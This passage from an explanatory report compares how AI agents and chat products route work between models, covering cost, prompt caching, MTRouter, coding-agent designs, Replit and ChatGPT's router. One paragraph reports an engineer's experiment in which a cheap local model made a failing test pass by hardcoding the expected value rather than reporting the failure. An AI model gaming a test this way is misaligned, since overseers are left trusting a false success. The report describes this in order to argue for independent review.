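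The prompt cache is another reason to doubt the dollar savings, because the published costs use a single price for all input. DeepSeek (2026) notes that cached reading often makes up a large share of an agent's costs. The Next Web reports a cached price of $0.003 per million tokens, or double that at peak times. Even the peak price is lower than the price Li and colleagues assumed for new input to Qwen.

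With the token counts from the SymPy fix, DeepSeek alone would cost about 1.7 cents without a cache and 0.4 cents if it could reuse all the earlier text. A routed agent would save less from caching, because its two models can't share a cache.

### Paying for the search

The reported costs cover the test tasks, including Qwen's calls to name each subtask, but not the search for a good router. In each of six rounds, the program ran four routers on the training and validation tasks, before and after Codex wrote the instructions. For SWE-bench Verified, that comes to 6 × 4 × 2 × 64 = 3,072 task runs. This count excludes Codex's own work and the initial runs with each model.

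If those runs cost half as much on average as DeepSeek alone, a router's 8.1% saving would cover their cost after about 19,000 bugs. The ALFWorld search needs twice as many runs, but its 75.3% saving would cover their cost after about 4,100 tasks. To break even, a company would have to complete that many similar tasks before a new model or a price change made the table out of date.

### MTRouter learns from recorded runs

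*MTRouter* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system with four of the same authors, chooses a model at every step without first sorting steps into subtasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 29,693 runs on ScienceWorld and Humanity's Last Exam for about $1,620, using six models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Some runs used one model throughout, and others used a randomly chosen model at each step.

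A small network then learned to predict how a run would end from its history so far and the model chosen for the next step. Its target was

*final score* − Σ *error penalty*

where the sum covers errors at that step and later. Serious errors and those near the end carry larger penalties. When the system is in use, it picks the model with the highest prediction at each step.

The target has no separate term for cost. The runs had a spending limit, so an expensive choice lowers the target only if it helps end a run too early. MTRouter could therefore pick GPT-5 over a much cheaper model for a tiny expected gain.

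The table shows the main results. ScienceWorld scores here run from −100 to 100, so they aren't comparable with the success rates above.

| Method | ScienceWorld score | Cost | Humanity's Last Exam | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 48.4 | $13.9 | 25.1% | $61.8 |
| Random model at each step | 21.7 | $3.9 | 20.0% | $16.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 asked to choose | 19.8 | $12.2 | 24.0% | $56.2 |
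| Router-R1, retrained | 42.1 | $12.6 | 24.2% | $51.9 |
| MTRouter | 53.8 | $5.7 | 26.0% | $35.0 |

MTRouter beats GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam by about three questions out of 359, so its main benefit there is the 43% saving. On ScienceWorld, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to choose the model worked no better than choosing at random and cost three times as much, which is consistent with the test of Qwen's difficulty judgements.

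MTRouter also switched models less often than Router-R1, about 5 times compared with about 20 in successful ScienceWorld runs. After an error, MTRouter kept the same model 90% of the time, compared with 38% for Router-R1, and MTRouter's next step was more likely to succeed. An invalid command is often easy to correct, so switching at the first error can waste money. Fewer switches also preserve more of the prompt cache.

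When Li and colleagues retrained MTRouter with DeepSeek and Qwen, it scored below DeepSeek alone on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 71.88% of tasks for $2.38. A shortage of training tasks is a more likely cause than having only two models. The original MTRouter learned from 1,291 tasks across two benchmarks, about five times as many per benchmark as the retrained version had for any benchmark. Having only two models doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a two-model version in the original experiments still beat GPT-5 on ScienceWorld.

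RSI-Router can work with fewer tasks because Codex can already predict roughly how a bug fix or a shopping trip proceeds, and can test new assignments rather than rely on old records. A company with thousands of logged runs might still prefer MTRouter's approach, but the logs would need to include runs that switch models. MTRouter scored 47.2 on ScienceWorld, slightly below GPT-5 alone, when its training data left out the random runs.

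## Coding agents and ChatGPT: automatic model choice in products

RSI-Router fills in its table of subtasks and models by running thousands of tests. Developers of open-source coding agents usually write a much simpler table by hand, if they use more than one model at all. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 such agents and recorded how each chooses a model.

### How 13 coding agents choose a model

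| What determines the model | Agents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because one model does everything by default | Agentless, mini-swe-agent, OpenHands | 3 |
| The role, stage or mode | Aider, Cline, OpenCode, Prometheus | 4 |
| The attempt | AutoCodeRover, SWE-agent | 2 |
| Whether the call does the work or judges it | Codex CLI, DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools | 3 |
| An automatic classifier | Gemini CLI | 1 |

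By Rombaut's count, ten of the 13 agents can use several models, mostly to save money, but the accompanying list of strategies covers only nine. The tenth, DARS-Agent, is in the fourth row here because a separately trained reviewer picks its final patch.

mini-swe-agent sends every call to the same model. Aider has a main model for coding and a "weak model" that summarises old conversation and writes commit messages, the short notes that describe a change. In one of its modes, the main model only plans, and a third model turns the plan into edits. Prometheus goes further and fixes a model for each stage. Its advanced model analyses the bug, edits the code and selects the patch, while a cheaper one retrieves code and runs the tests.

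SWE-agent can try again from scratch with the next model on a list. This resembles a cascade, but the next model doesn't have to be larger. Codex CLI has a second model that checks whether a proposed action is risky, and is the only one of the 13 to use an extra model for safety.

Gemini CLI has the most elaborate method. It tries seven rules in order and uses the first model choice that results. The early rules cover simple cases, such as when the user has already picked a model. Later rules use a classifier, which can be a small Gemma model running on the user's computer to avoid paying for a call to choose the model.

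Learned routing is rare in these tools, and Rombaut lists no agent that escalates when a small model's confidence falls. Cline comes closest to letting a model hand work to another model, because its model can switch between planning and acting modes and the user can assign a different model to each.

The sample leaves out Claude Code and Cursor's backend, whose source code isn't public, so commercial products may use more learned routing than the sample shows. Fixed roles also have a practical advantage. For example, a commit message depends only on the change, so the cheap model can write it without reading the whole session.

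### Where a coding agent's tokens go

A coding agent's main expense is rereading its session. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The average bug fix used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they examined more closely, reading earlier text from the prompt cache was the largest cost in every phase, even though cached tokens have the lowest price.

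It is also hard to predict how many tokens a task will use. On average, the most expensive of four attempts at a bug cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the expensive attempts, agents more often went back to view and edit the same files, and accuracy stopped improving beyond a moderate level of spending. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to forecast their own token use, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated it. This is a problem for routing because switching models has an upfront cost, and whether the switch is worth that cost depends on how much work remains.

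### Switching models after 100,000 tokens

Anthropic's prices, listed in the table in US dollars per million tokens, show how large the upfront cost can be. The Fable and Opus prices come from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and the Haiku prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. The Sonnet prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, but the cache-read price is halved, as announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026).

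| Model | Ordinary input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Haiku 5.5, prompts over 100,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 2.50 |
| Haiku 5.5, shorter prompts | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Suppose an agent has been using Fable and has 100,000 tokens of history in Fable's cache. Each further step adds 1,000 input tokens and produces 500 output tokens. The agent can stay with Fable, or switch to a cheaper model for one or ten steps and then return.

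| Model for these steps | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 5.0 cents | 50.9 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | 42.4 cents | 93.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7 cents | 51.8 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 6.2 cents | 22.7 cents |

The single-step figures use the ordinary input price because the cheaper model won't read the history again. The ten-step figures include the cost of writing the history to the cheaper model's cache. Both include about one cent per step for Fable to read the new text when it resumes.

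Switching to any of the three cheaper models for a single step costs more than staying with Fable. Fable can reread the history from its cache for 2 cents, while Opus has to process it from scratch for 40. Opus would need more than 90 steps in a row to break even, because its cache reads cost the same as Fable's and it saves money only on new text and output. Sonnet breaks even at the eleventh step and Haiku at the second. Even if Haiku needed 20 steps to do the work of ten, it would cost only 40 cents.

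These figures hold only if Fable's cache is still there when the agent returns. If it expires after the usual five minutes, Fable has to write the 100,000 tokens to the cache again, which costs a dollar. The ten-step detour through Haiku would then cost $1.21, more than twice as much as staying with Fable.

Switching from Haiku to Fable also has a high upfront cost. Bringing Fable into a Haiku session of the same length costs 83 cents for one step and $1.49 for ten, so one ten-step handover is much cheaper than ten one-step handovers if the cache expires between them. Starting with Haiku can still save money overall. If Haiku builds up the 100,000 tokens over 100 steps and Fable then takes ten, the session costs $1.58, compared with $4.50 for using Fable throughout. The saving depends on Haiku having made useful progress in its 100 steps.

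A model with a lower token price can still cost more per task. Franzen reports that Opus at maximum effort averaged $12.82 per task on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, while Fable at high effort averaged $6.72 for nearly the same score.

### Routing that accounts for the cache

According to Kumar and Pandey (2026) in *TurnCost*, moving a full history to a cheaper model for one step saves money on reading only if the cheaper model's ordinary input price is below the stronger model's cache-read price. Fable's cache-read price is 20 cents per million tokens. Only Haiku's input price is lower, and only on shorter prompts. With a history of 90,000 tokens, a single Haiku step would cost 1.9 cents and a Fable step 4.8 cents.

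Kumar and Pandey reconstructed 600 recorded coding runs and simulated a cache that never expired. The cache supplied 98.6% of the input tokens, so charging the ordinary price for all input overstated the cost about sevenfold. When the cache worked 75% as well, the cost was overstated 2.4-fold. The costs reported for AgentRouter, SWE-Router and MTRouter don't account for the lower price of cached input, so their savings could shrink or disappear in long sessions. In Li and colleagues' tests, switching models at random raised the cost of fixing bugs, even without counting the loss of the cache.

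An agent can avoid most of the switching cost by giving the cheap model a separate job with a short history. In the example above, Fable could write 500 tokens of instructions for Haiku, which would start with 5,000 tokens of context, take ten steps and return a 500-token report. This would cost about 6 cents, including Fable's step to write the instructions, compared with 51 cents for Fable to take the ten steps itself. Five of the agents that Rombaut studied can start such subagents, though not always with a different model. However, the instructions may leave out something important, as the condensed rules did in Lehrburger's insurance test.

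Delegating very small jobs saves little. Kumar and Pandey tested having a cheap model summarise individual tool results, and found that truncating the results saved as much. Half of them were under about 300 tokens, so there was little to remove. The number of steps explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, compared with 4% for the average size of a tool result. Some of that link is automatic, because each step adds to the cost, but it suggests that a cheap model can easily lose its price advantage by taking unnecessary steps.

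Newer routers account for the prompt cache when choosing a model. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes one that estimates how much of the prompt is still cached for each model, including models used several turns earlier. This is more accurate than applying a fixed penalty to every switch, because returning to a recently used model can require little reprocessing of the prompt.

Staying with the current model can raise costs or lower accuracy. In a simulation of tool-calling conversations, *Switchcraft* compared choosing a model at every turn with keeping the current one for as long as it seemed good enough. Keeping it raised the cost by 7.3%, even with caching taken into account, at similar accuracy. An expensive model can cost more with a cache than a cheap one without, especially when there is little history to reread. Choosing only once, at the first turn, cut costs by 19.2% but lowered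 answer accuracy by almost six percentage points.

### Replit's automatic router

Replit, whose agent builds apps from written requests, made automatic routing available to all its users in August 2026. According to Replit's *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026), the company tests models on real tasks to learn which kinds of work suit them, then matches each task to a model as the task develops. Users start in a free mode. Replit notifies them when their work moves to a more powerful mode that may cost money, and they can refuse the move. Subscribers on some plans can pick a model themselves, and company administrators can limit the router to approved models.

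Replit gives one measured result, the same output quality as an earlier version of its Max Mode at 65% lower cost. It doesn't describe the tasks, the models or how it judged quality. The comparison can't show how much of the saving came from routing, because switching every task from an expensive model to a newer, cheaper one could save a similar amount. A more useful baseline would be the best single model available at the same cost.

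Replit's broader claim, that routing puts every user "at the apex of speed, quality and cost", is marketing. Its router may well be good, but when Wang, White and colleagues tested six other commercial routers on single questions, none did better than a random mix of two well-chosen models.

In *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026), an engineer who runs agents on three tiers of models recommends using a cheap model if someone can write the test for success before the work starts, and a frontier model if the step involves deciding what is correct. He found this more reliable than routing by difficulty.

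The cheap model's work also needs an independent check. Mane set a task in which the agent should have reported a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, the local model made the test pass by writing the expected value directly into the code. A router that relied on the test result would have kept the work with the cheap model and recorded a success. Mane's solution is to have the stronger model review the change and the specification without rereading the session that produced them. These are one engineer's experiments, and all 13 configurations used models from the same family.

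### ChatGPT's router

ChatGPT has the best-known automatic router, which chooses a model for chat messages rather than for an agent's subtasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said the choice depended on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". It also said it would keep training the router on when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct.

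The day after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router that switches between models had been down for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI adjusted how the router chose models and promised to show more clearly which model was answering.

Many users objected that OpenAI had removed older models from the menu, including GPT-4o, when it released the two new ones. Some valued GPT-4o's conversational style, and others had built their work around its behaviour. Even a perfect router between the new models wouldn't have helped them. Within a week, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and added a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking settings.

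A second dispute began in September 2025, when OpenAI started sending some sensitive or emotional messages to a different model. Users who had selected GPT-4o complained that ChatGPT was overriding their choice without telling them. OpenAI replied that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

Anthropic also changes models for safety reasons. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, most Claude apps automatically send queries flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Opus 5. The fallback models are less capable, so the aim is to limit what the user can do with the answer rather than to improve it or save money.

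In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically routing users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, to reasoning models. They got the fast model by default and had to select reasoning themselves. *Wired* reported that the router had hurt ChatGPT's daily user numbers because many people didn't want to wait for a better answer. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

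### Automatic choice and user control

The main argument for automatic choice is that most people never use the model menu. Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% after the GPT-5 launch, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. The increase is large, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning was used on the questions that needed it. Another argument is that models change so often that even an informed user's choice can soon be out of date.

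A router doesn't have all the information needed to choose the best model. One user may ask a question out of curiosity, while another may ask the same question to make a medical decision. A user may also be in a hurry, prefer a familiar style or have files that only an approved model is allowed to read. Developers have another reason to specify the model themselves. If it can change without notice, they can't tell whether a new failure comes from their own code.

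The company running the router also has a financial interest in which model is chosen. It saves money by using a cheap model under a flat subscription, but may earn more from an expensive one if it charges by use. Users can't check for either bias unless they can see which model ran and what it cost.

A chat product can meet most of these objections by choosing a model automatically, showing its name and letting the user override the choice. The override matters more in a long agent session, where an unwanted switch can cost a dollar in lost cache and the new model's mistakes stay in the code. Warning users before an expensive run would also help. Models' forecasts of their own token use are too inaccurate for a price quote, but Bai and colleagues think they may be good enough to flag such runs and ask the user for approval.
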